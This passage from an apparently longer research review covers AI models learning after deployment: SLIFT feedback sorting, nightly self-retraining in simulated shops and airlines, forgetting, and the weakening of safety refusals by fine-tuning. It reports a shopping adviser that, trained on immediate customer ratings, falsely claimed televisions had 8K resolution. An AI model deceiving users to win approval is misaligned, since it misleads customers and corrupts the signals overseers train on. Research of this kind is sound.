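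The test looked for surface features, such as "well done!" in the teacher's comments. In one example from the paper, the original agent wrote only that the correct answer was 189 hours. The trained agent wrote several paragraphs, with emojis and the words "Brilliant work!" The teacher had asked for warmth, but the same style would be unwelcome in the teaching assistant's grading.

Wang and colleagues also used the judge's votes to train agents in simulation. Adding a vote for each step to the reward for the final result raised scores from 0.19 to 0.25 for a tool-using agent, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operated graphical interfaces. These results support judging individual steps, but the experiments involved no users, and the researchers tested the graphical agent on tasks it had trained on.

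In long tasks, the next event may not reveal what went wrong. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes an agent that made up a customer's details and searched a database for them, which returned only a message that no such user was found. The paper's method, HINT, condenses what happened later in the task into short feedback on each turn and uses that feedback for self-distillation. Training then focuses on the point where the agent made its mistake. On three benchmarks, HINT matched or outperformed GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, with one eighth as many practice attempts.

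Wang and colleagues name poisoning and privacy as unsolved problems. Misleading corrections could damage a model that trains on them directly, and a model trained on one person's work may store private information that an attacker could try to extract.

### When a correction should apply

SDPO and OpenClaw-RL compute what a correction should change, but they don't determine which future requests it should affect. Before either method, *RLVF* (2024) found that models trained on a short piece of written feedback also changed their behaviour on unrelated requests, a problem the paper calls overgeneralization. Its remedy, C3PO, generates examples where the feedback applies and others where the model's behaviour should stay the same, then trains on both. C3PO reduced overgeneralization considerably, but it requires a clear general instruction to start from.

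Real messages often mix several kinds of feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes SLIFT, a method that splits a message into separate points and sorts them by how they relate to the original request. Let $V(x)$ be the set of all fully correct responses to request $x$, and $V(x;c)$ the subset that also satisfies point $c$.

| Label | Condition | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
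| Fix | $V(x;c)=V(x)$, so every correct response satisfies the point | Correcting a fact |
| Spec | $V(x;c)$ is a smaller, non-empty part of $V(x)$ | Asking for an analogy from the kitchen |
| Null | The point is unclear, irrelevant, contradictory or a separate request | Asking for an unrelated poem |

The vegan pasta is a Spec, because a good recipe doesn't have to be vegan. The new function name should be a Fix, since a script that crashes is wrong. But the original model assigns the labels based only on the request and the point. If it learned the name `load_table` in training, it may treat the correction as a contradiction and label it Null. The correct label also depends on the user's version of the library, which the request may not mention.

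SLIFT trains two LoRA adapters on the same frozen model. The Generalist learns only from Fixes, which should become default behaviour. Its training is a form of SDPO in which the added context contains the Fixes instead of the whole message. The loss at each token is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{G}\,\big\|\,p^{H}\big) + 0.5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{G}\,\big\|\,p^{B}\big)$$

where $p^G$ is the Generalist's distribution, $p^H$ the original model's with the Fixes in view, and $p^B$ the original model's without them. The last term keeps the Generalist near its old behaviour. In the example about wet water, if the only choices after "YES" are a comma or stopping, the loss is smallest when the comma has a probability of about 0.12, instead of the 0.05 that SDPO aims for.

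The Specialist learns from Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with brief revision instructions. After APPLY, the Generalist revises its answer once. In one case, the Generalist had drafted an email asking a manager for feedback. The Specialist suggested a shorter opening and bullet points so that a busy manager could scan it more easily.

During training, the software marks a case as APPLY only if something in the request or the answer makes the refinement relevant, not just because an earlier user asked for it. The Specialist can therefore learn that emails to managers should be brief, but not that a particular person is vegan, because it has no information about who is asking. To handle personal facts like that, the system would still need a saved note, a personal adapter or a description like Jin and colleagues' personas.

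The researchers compared these choices on new questions from MemoryBench. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Best of six search and memory methods | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| SDPO on the whole message | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Generalist trained on Fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Generalist trained on Fixes and Specs | 52.3 | 51.1 |
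| Complete SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Training on the Fixes alone worked better than training on whole messages. Adding Specs to the same adapter helped one model slightly and hurt the other, while a separate Specialist improved both. The Specialist edited fewer than one in five answers in every test of Ministral. It needed KEEP examples in its training to learn when to leave an answer alone. Without them, Ministral's IFEval score was 57.6 instead of 69.7.

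Some of the Specialist's benefit may come simply from checking each answer again before the user sees it. The paper doesn't test this by having an untrained model review the answers.

SLIFT also improved results with real feedback from WildFB, the data that had lowered SDPO's scores. It raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.7 and its IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4, while its MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.2 points. Ministral gained 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.8 on IFEval. This is the best evidence so far that selecting what to learn from a message matters, although it comes from the team that designed the selection method.

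Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points in WildFB as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. By this standard, about four fifths of what users wrote shouldn't change the model's default behaviour. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by contrast, classified nearly half of real feedback as applying to everyone who asks the same question. The definitions differ, since many people may welcome a change that isn't needed for a correct answer.

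SLIFT's labels are also imperfect. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, checked 500 WildFB points that SLIFT had labelled as Fixes. It gave 84% the same label and labelled 9% as Specs. Labelling a Spec as a Fix trains the Generalist to apply one user's preference to everyone.

Qwen3.7-Max also rated whether the feedback was usable, meaning relevant, justified, specific and possible to act on. It rated the feedback usable in 97% of MemoryBench tasks, which had simulated users, and in 50% of WildFB tasks, which had real ones. The gap was nearly as large when similar kinds of tasks were compared. This is a reason to expect slower progress with real people than in the personalization experiments of Kleine Buening and Wang and their colleagues, which used only simulated users.

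One further experiment with SLIFT came closer to learning during deployment. Qwen3-8B trained on feedback from half of the MemoryBench tasks, answered the other half, and trained again on simulated feedback about its new answers. Its test score rose from 49.2 to 53.1 and then 54.9 with SLIFT, but only to 50.1 and then 50.6 with SDPO. SLIFT's second update raised the score less than half as much as its first, and two updates are too few to show whether a model that trains every night would keep improving.

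## A small model retrained every night on its own work

A model that retrains every night has to choose which of the day's attempts to learn from. In everyday use nobody checks most of its work, so it has to rely on its own evaluation or the user's reaction. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared these options over 127 simulated "lives", nearly all lasting between two weeks and a year. Earlier chatbots that learned from their users went through only a few rounds of training.

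### Earlier chatbots that learned after release

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a small chatbot for casual conversation and paid crowdworkers to use it. A classifier estimated from each message whether the person was satisfied. If so, the chatbot saved the message as an example of what to say at that point in a conversation. If not, the chatbot asked what it should have said and saved the answer. When tested on picking the right reply out of 20, it was correct 30.3% of the time after training on 20,000 ordinary examples, and 39.7% after the researchers added 60,000 examples of each new kind.

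Training the chatbot to imitate its own replies made it worse, so the researchers didn't do this in the final system. Accuracy fell to 19.3% when they added those replies to the training data, and to 22.7% when they added only the ones that seemed to have satisfied people. People's reactions were also a better guide to mistakes than the chatbot's confidence. With 1,000 training examples, the classifier that judged those reactions caught 84% of the mistakes, and 84% of the replies it flagged were mistakes. Flagging low-confidence replies caught almost every mistake, but only 39% of the flagged replies were wrong.

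In August 2022 Meta put a much larger chatbot on a public website, where users could rate its replies and say what was wrong with them. The title of the paper on it, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), describes an agent that "continually" learns. According to a footnote, though, the model is trained in large batches and "not updated online", so this was closer to a series of periodic releases.

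*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the next version, BlenderBot 3x. The website had produced 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, but about 30% of the users were abusive or tried to provoke the chatbot. In tests with a small version, adding all of the chatbot's logged replies to the training data hardly helped, because good and bad replies were mixed together. Having a reward model first label each reply as good or bad helped much more. That reward model learned from both users' ratings and crowdworkers' labels. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels alone was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one trained on users' ratings.

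After three rounds of training, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the full-size model's replies as good, up from 85.3%. Users of the website liked 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for the old version, but these reactions came too late to influence the training. Between rounds, the reward model scored the chatbot's new replies, and many of the labels it was trained on came from paid people. Kongsilp's experiments do without this outside help.

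### One day in a simulated life

Most of the experiments use Qwen3 0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone, and WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. Each day the model receives 30 requests, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60. It searches the shop and opens product pages until it buys something or reaches 15 steps. A simulated user then reacts to the result, and a judge decides which attempts to use for training.

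At night, the software trains a LoRA adapter to imitate the day's lessons together with recent older ones. Mixing in old examples, called replay, is a standard way to limit forgetting. The replay holds the last 150 steps, or about 40 to 50 purchases. On most mornings, the model is also tested on a fixed set of 50 requests that it never trains on, and scored from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases match them.

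If the judge rejects an attempt, the model tries again with the user's comment as a hint. If the second attempt succeeds, it becomes a lesson, and the two attempts form a preference pair for DPO. In lives where the model learns from the true outcome, it gets no second attempts.

The test mainly measures whether the model finishes a purchase. Before training, it bought something for 19% of the requests, and the average purchase scored 67, which gives an overall score of about 13. After two weeks of learning from the true outcome, it bought something 99% of the time, but the average purchase scored 63. The model had learned to press the "Buy Now" button but was no better at choosing products. Results for a skill this simple may not carry over to subtler ones.

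### Five judges

Kongsilp compared five kinds of judge:

- The true outcome accepts any attempt that scores at least half of the possible points. No deployed system would have this information.
- The stated verdict is a fixed rule that knows which kind of reaction the simulated user chose to give, so it never misreads one.
- The model can judge its own attempt from its steps and what it bought.
- The model can also judge its attempt with the user's words in its prompt.
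- A separate model, which never changes during a life, can judge from the user's reaction alone. Kongsilp built three versions of this reaction reader.

There were also two simulated users, one plain and one realistic. The plain user gave a fixed kind of sentence for each outcome and stayed silent a fifth of the time. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the realistic user's messages, and this user could also give up politely, settle for a poor result or move on without comment. The table shows average test scores, most of them averaged over five lives. The year-long results come from separate lives.

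| Judge | Simulated user | Score on day 14 | Score in longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 | 61 after a year (one life) |
| Stated verdict | Plain | 41.6 | – |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 | – |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 | 5 after a year |
| Reaction reader, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 | – |
| Reaction reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 | – |
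| Reaction reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 | 14.7 after 60 days |
| No training | Plain | 14.2 | – |

With the true outcome and the realistic user, the score was almost the same on day 14 (62 to 63) and day 60 (61.8), so the loop itself can run for a long time without damaging the model.

### Decay under self-judgment

When the model judged its own work, it improved quickly at first. After a week, the runs that used only its own judgment averaged 55, close to the 62 reached using the true outcome. The runs in which it also read the user's words averaged 45. In the second week, all nine of these runs got worse, and one fell to 0.

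More time didn't help in the year-long experiment, where five lives with the user's words peaked at about 52 around day 6 and fell back to their starting score of 15 by day 14. Three ended the year at 0. Kongsilp also tried adapters meant to protect old learning, for example by freezing the existing adapter every two days and adding a new one. The four designs averaged 46 to 53 on day 7 but only 26 to 38 on day 14.

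Bad lessons are one possible cause, since 17% to 47% of the lessons in self-judged lives were failed attempts. But the self-judged lives with more failures did only slightly worse than the others. Self-judged lives also trained on second attempts and preference pairs, unlike the lives with the true outcome, and Kongsilp ran no experiment to separate the effect of this difference in training from the effect of the judge. A model with 0.6 billion parameters is also a weak judge. A larger one might decline more slowly or not at all, but nobody has tested this over as many updates.

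### Thanks for a failed purchase

The reaction reader is another copy of Qwen3 0.6B with its own adapter. It receives the request, what the user did next and the user's words, but not the model's actions or the result. It scores the reaction as 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one thing missing) or 0 (wrong), or marks it as unclear. Attempts scored 100 become lessons, those scored 80 become lessons with half the weight, and unclear reactions add nothing to the training data. The reader stays frozen, so training the working model can't gradually make the scoring more lenient.

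Version 1 learned from labelled reactions in WildFB, the collection of real feedback that the SLIFT experiments also used. Over two weeks, it accepted at most seven lessons per life, compared with 247 to 274 for the true outcome, yet four of the five lives reached scores of 34 to 59. The stated verdict also accepted at most seven per life, all of them real successes, and three of its lives reached 54 to 61. Evidently, a few good examples are enough for the model to learn how to complete a purchase.

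For version 2, Kongsilp had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, label reactions from six public datasets and write extra examples of difficult ones, such as sarcasm. This version was used with the realistic user, who gives up about half the time when the model buys nothing. In one case the model failed to buy the loafers, and the user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader scored this reaction 100, and the failed attempt became a training example.

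Three of the five lives learned from between one and three such reactions on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next morning and never recovered, while the other two lives reached 55 and 57. The collapse sustains itself because a model that never buys anything has no successes to learn from. With 30 requests a day, about 15 users would give up, and version 2 classified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, which would add roughly two more bad lessons every day. In the collapsed lives, at least 96% of lessons were failed attempts.

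Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort don't count as clear. On reactions recorded in the earlier lives, this change cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. It also lowered the share of plain acceptances recognized as approval from 70% to 59%.

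With version 3, four of the five lives scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

This improves on the WebShop user, but it isn't an independent test. Kongsilp, the study's only author, designed the simulated user and then built version 3 after seeing how version 2 had failed. The instructions for labelling version 3's training data include an example almost identical to the user's message about the loafers. Polite give-ups may also be rarer among real people, though misreading one on the first night was enough to ruin a life. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench with 451 people and found the simulated customers more polite and more verbose.

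### Good lessons that were too few

Kongsilp extended the version 3 lives to 60 days. The four that had done well scored 36 to 44 on day 30 but 9 to 22 on day 60, about as low as the self-judged lives. Yet only 2% to 10% of the lessons in those four lives were failed attempts.

Lessons were scarce because the reader counted only clear approval, which is rare. These lives gained about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when lessons were based on the true outcome, and learned from only 10% to 13% of their own good attempts. But scarcity doesn't fully explain the decline, since the lives with version 1 had even fewer lessons and mostly kept their gains, at least for two weeks.

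Repetition may have contributed to the decline. At two lessons a day, each lesson stays in the replay for about three weeks, so the model trains on the same few purchases night after night, whereas at 20 a day new lessons replace the old ones within two or three days. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true outcome to two lessons a day to test whether the decline comes from the small number of lessons or from something about the reader's choices.

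### Failed attempts and final scores

Kongsilp pooled 97 two-week lives from all the WebShop experiments to see what predicts a good result. Lives with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. Without the lives that used the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61.

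This correlation is partly circular, because bad lessons can make a model stop buying, and a model that has stopped buying can produce only bad lessons. The first night gives better evidence, because all lives start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. None of the other 13 collapsed. Twelve ended at 28 or higher, and one, which never received a lesson, ended at 6.

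First-night lessons probably matter so much because there are at most six of them, so a single failure can make up a large part of the training. A developer could reduce this risk by waiting for more lessons before training. When Kongsilp had version 2 wait for five new lessons before each training session and gave long attempts no extra weight, two of five lives collapsed, compared with three without these changes. The difference is too small to show that waiting helps.

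### Customers who couldn't see the result

On WebShop, the simulated user always knows whether the purchase was right. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the simulated customer sees only the conversation, not the database that shows whether the agent succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company.

Kongsilp trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 30 days, with three lives for each combination of model and judge. The models practised on airline and retail tasks, and the test also included telecom tasks, which they never practised. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the models completed before and after the 30 days.

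| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 100% |
| 1.7B, reaction reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 100% |
| 0.6B, reaction reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 20% |

When version 3 of the reader was the judge, 80% of the lessons were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. In one case, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't finish the job, but the customer called the result perfect, and the reader scored the reaction 100.

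The larger model's airline results show the damage most clearly. All three lives with the true outcome ended at 35%, while the three with the reader ended at 6%, 0% and 0%. The other differences are less certain, because changes of under 10 points could be chance and no life ran without training. Telecom scores fell even with the true outcome, perhaps because about three quarters of the lessons were about airlines. The next section discusses this kind of forgetting.

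It is also unclear why the smaller model's airline score didn't fall. Kongsilp attributes this to the model receiving few lessons, but it averaged 2.4 a day, only slightly fewer than the larger model's 2.6.

These customers were sincerely satisfied, and the reader had interpreted them correctly. A reaction reflects only what the user knows, so even a perfect reader couldn't have detected the failures from it. The polite give-ups on WebShop were a different problem, because the user knew that the purchase had failed and a better reader could notice this.

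Evidence from another team suggests that the problem isn't specific to Kongsilp's setup. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations from τ²-bench without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A judge's access to information mattered more than how well it understood the customer's mood. In a larger set of conversations, the failure rate was 40.2% overall but only 20.0% among those accepted by a language model that saw the agent's actions and checked whether the task was resolved.

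### Feedback after the outcome is known

One remedy is to ask users again once they can see what happened. Li and colleagues had language models simulate users who asked an agent to do tasks on websites, such as sending an email or booking a stay. When the agent reported back, the simulated users thought 56% of 800 failed tasks were done. After seeing what had changed on the site, they thought 27% were done. Some of the tasks weren't really failures, because the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step.

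The timing of feedback also affects what a model learns from it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping adviser on simulated customers' ratings. Each customer's outcome scored −1 for buying a product without a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1, depending on price, for buying a suitable product. When customers rated the adviser right after the conversation, its ratings rose during training, but the customers' average outcome score fell below zero. In one example, the adviser claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

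Liang and colleagues then showed the customers a simulated outcome of their purchase before asking for a rating. This raised both the ratings and the real value, and the adviser now said that none of the televisions had 8K. The adviser trained this way also served real participants better in an online study. A mathematical result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) also points to partial observation as the cause. If people judge from only part of what happened, training favours behaviour that looks good to them, whether or not it is good.

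In Kongsilp's experiments, the customers were already satisfied with failed work. Training on those conversations was enough to spread the failures, so the model did not need to learn to deceive anyone.

Developers could wait for real outcomes instead of simulating them. Kongsilp proposes learning from what users do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, and Cursor already does something similar by measuring whether an edit stays in the codebase. These signals would be more frequent than clear praise, but they may arrive days after the attempt, too late for that night's training.

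## Forgetting, safety training and evaluation under repeated updates

Kongsilp's models got worse at telecom tasks even when they trained each night only on real successes. A model uses the same weights for all its abilities, so training on airline bookings can also change how it handles phone contracts. Researchers call a severe loss of ability like this catastrophic forgetting. Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, so they can forget that too. Safety test results from before an update may therefore no longer hold after it.

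### RL's Razor

Two training methods can teach a model the same task but cause it to lose very different amounts of its existing ability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor*. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and trained OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct answers from elsewhere, such as DeepSeek R1's solutions to the mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and got a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

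A model can forget less by learning less, so one study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly moved as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with losses in old abilities, which were largest in mathematics.

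The explanation starts from the fact that a task usually has many right answers. Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, a common right answer with 0.3 and a rarer right answer with 0.1. Training can make it perfect in several ways:

| Model | Wrong | Common right answer | Rarer right answer | KL(new, base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right answers kept in proportion | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
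| Only the common right answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Only the rarer right answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

For the model that keeps the right answers in proportion, the KL divergence is

$$0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.3}+0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.1}=\log 2.5\approx 0.92$$

and for the model that gives only the rarer one it is $\log(1/0.1)\approx 2.30$. Supervised fine-tuning produces the last model if the dataset happens to contain only the rarer answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens right answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that under idealized conditions it ends at the perfect model closest to the base, here the one at 0.92. Real networks don't meet those conditions exactly, but even one that settled on the common answer would stay well below 2.30.

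KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, and the paper uses both orders. The theorem and the table use KL(new, base), which averages over the new model's answers. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(base, new), which averages over the base model's answers to prompts from the new task. In the example, KL(base, new) is infinite for every perfect model, because none of them ever gives the wrong answer that the base model gave 60% of the time. If the wrong answer instead keeps a probability of 0.01, and the last model also gives the common right answer with probability 0.01, KL(base, new) is 2.09 for the proportional model and 3.25 for the last one. Both directions therefore rank these two models in the same order.

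The researchers tested the link between KL and forgetting over hundreds of runs of a tiny network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Any even label counted as right for an even digit, so this task also had many solutions. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. KL(base, new) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting and KL(new, base) 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%. When the researchers calculated the labels with the lowest KL and trained the network to imitate them, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so imitation causes little forgetting if its target is close to what the model already does.

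On the chemistry task, the researchers also tested which part of reinforcement learning protects old abilities. A model that only imitated its own correct answers retained about as much as one that also learned from its wrong answers. SimPO, an offline preference method related to DPO, retained about as little as supervised fine-tuning when it trained on other models' responses. On-policy data therefore seems to limit forgetting as well as raise peak performance, as Google DeepMind found. But each model learned only one new task, from a fixed dataset with checkable answers and without user feedback.

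### Forgetting with reinforcement learning

Other researchers have found a looser link between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52, and models with higher KL did not always forget more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly.

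A deployed model would encounter many new tasks in turn, which is a harder test. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five datasets one after another: medical pictures, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy on the five datasets, measured right after training on each one and again after training on all five.

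| Method | Right after learning | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a newer relative of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, the paper's method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning still forgot less than imitation, but without a KL penalty it lost 11 to 14 points. Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty measures drift on the wrong prompts, because it compares the old and new models on the task in training, while forgetting happens on earlier tasks. A model can stay close to its old behaviour on financial charts and still change a lot on medical pictures. They write that the penalty "fails to mitigate forgetting", which is too strong for this model, since the penalty reduced the loss from 10.9 points to 6.5. Their method, CPO, needs no old data. After each task it marks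 the weights that moved most and penalizes later changes to them. Protecting an equally large random set of weights hardly helped.

Forgetting also depends on the kind of model. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in robot models that learned several tasks in a row when training combined a large pretrained model, on-policy reinforcement learning and a LoRA adapter. If any one of the three was missing, the robots forgot earlier tasks.

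A model can even forget while training on a single dataset. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. If it solves a problem every time, it has no difference to learn from, and the skill can fade while it trains on other problems. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated this effect by saving the better-than-average answers from such a run and training fresh copies of the model to imitate them, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. With Llama 3.2 3B on coding problems in the original order, the score on each problem peaked an average of 41.8 points above its starting value, then fell 12.4 points by the end of training. With shuffled data, the average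 gain was 37.5 points and the loss was 4.3, so the shuffled copy finished ahead.

Shuffling did harm in Google DeepMind's experiment with IPO, but not with an imitation loss like the one Shen and colleagues used.

A model that learns during use can't shuffle answers it hasn't written yet into its training data, but it can replay old ones. Mixing in earlier successes reduced forgetting in all six imitation experiments, and also when Shen and colleagues added it to reinforcement learning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that replay combined with a weak KL penalty cut forgetting more than sevenfold without slowing learning. Kongsilp's nightly training also used replay, but replay preserves right and wrong lessons equally well.

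### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Safety training is easy to undo, perhaps because it is shallow. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites earlier findings that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, where the model begins either to refuse or to help. Fine-tuning a model to start every response with a direct answer may therefore weaken its refusals, even if the training data contains no harmful examples.

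Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. They imitated a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. They gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. They then trained it on mathematics, code or film reviews and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate was 66% for mathematics, 46% for code and 6% for film reviews.

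The team tried several continual learning methods. Learning without Forgetting keeps the model's internal state on the new data close to the original model's. Dark Experience Replay stores a few safety examples with the original model's scores for every possible token, and penalizes departures from those scores. Lisa, an existing safety method, alternates between safety examples and the customer's data. The table gives attack success rates after training on mathematics, with or without harmful examples mixed in. The last column shows how often the model then refused safe requests that sounded dangerous.

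| Method | Harmless data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Safe requests refused (10% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 1.3% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 3.0% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 14.4% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 18.0% |

The methods that replay safety examples preserved safety best, and needed only 250 examples. Cutting that number to 50 raised the attack success rate under Dark Experience Replay from 2.3% to 3.5%. Replay also lowered mathematics accuracy by about two points and caused many needless refusals. Learning without Forgetting looks like the best compromise until a fifth of the data is harmful. However, on all three tasks, the paper's main results list identical attack success rates for it with harmless data and with 10% harmful data, which may be a copying error. Elastic weight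 consolidation, which protects the weights most important to safety, left the attack success rate at 44.8% after mathematics training and more than halved the model's coding score.

Replay requires the developer to keep safety data and use it at every update. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for a method that needs no safety data. They measured the size of the gradient for each training example, which indicates how much that example would change the weights. The largest gradients often came from questions with a one-word answer, where the aligned model would have written a paragraph. Training on these examples moved the model back towards its state before alignment.

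Their method discards such examples and keeps the fifth whose gradients are closest to the median. They trained three models on four datasets in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. These are the attack success rates averaged over the four stages:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
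| KL penalty towards the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Selection by gradient size | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty hardly helped, which fits Luo and colleagues' argument that a penalty has to cover the behaviour it is meant to protect. Selecting by gradient size worked much better, although it needed 51% more computation and the rates for Llama varied widely between stages.

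This method could conflict with learning from corrections, because a useful correction often contains something the model considered unlikely. If the model gave `read` a probability of 0.02 where the function name begins, the gradient on that token's score is about ten times as large as for a token with a probability of 0.90 (0.98 compared with 0.10). In a long script, the other tokens would dilute this effect, but the method might discard a short answer consisting mainly of the new name. Bach and colleagues didn't test corrections and, like Alssum and colleagues, used only fine-tuning datasets.

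Ruellan (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two parts of replay, practising refusals and matching the original model's token scores. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B learned code, German summaries and science questions in sequence. Matching the scores alone lowered the attack success rate by an average of 5.4 points and raised needless refusals by 5.1. If the test sets are of equal size, that is nearly one extra needless refusal for every harmful answer prevented. Practising refusals added many more needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

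### Learning one set of preferences after another

In *LifeAlign* (AAAI 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on six preference datasets in a row, covering instructions, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness.

Their method changes the DPO loss so that pairs the model already ranks correctly have little effect:

$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\sigma(r))^2\log\sigma(r)$$

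Here $r$ is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, scaled by $\beta$. The first factor is 0.78 when $r$ is −2, 0.25 when it is 0 and 0.014 when it is 2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong, including old ones it has begun to forget. A new pair starts at $r = 0$, where the factor is only 0.25, although the researchers describe the loss as nearly identical to DPO's for new pairs.

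The method also replays some older pairs. After each dataset, it halves the part of the LoRA update that lies along the same directions as updates from earlier datasets. This is meant to stop new training from overwriting old preferences.

DeepSeek's chat model scored the results from 0 to 100. The middle column shows how much the average score on the first five datasets changed by the end, compared with right after the model learned each one.

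| Training | Change on earlier datasets | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset after another | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| With replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six datasets together | – | 57.0 |

LifeAlign did as well as training on all the datasets at once, which is normally the best result a developer can expect. Some forgetting remained with Mistral 7B, whose scores on earlier datasets fell by 1.7 points.

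LifeAlign was tested on six datasets, all fixed in advance, and the researchers leave trials in live systems to future work. Their benchmark also counts every loss of an old preference as a failure, although a user's correction may be meant to replace what the model learned before. The method has no way to distinguish outdated lessons from ones that should last. If the maintainers of the data library changed `read_table` back to `load_table`, for example, the new update would probably overlap with the earlier one, and LifeAlign would weaken the new one.

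### Why a safety test expires

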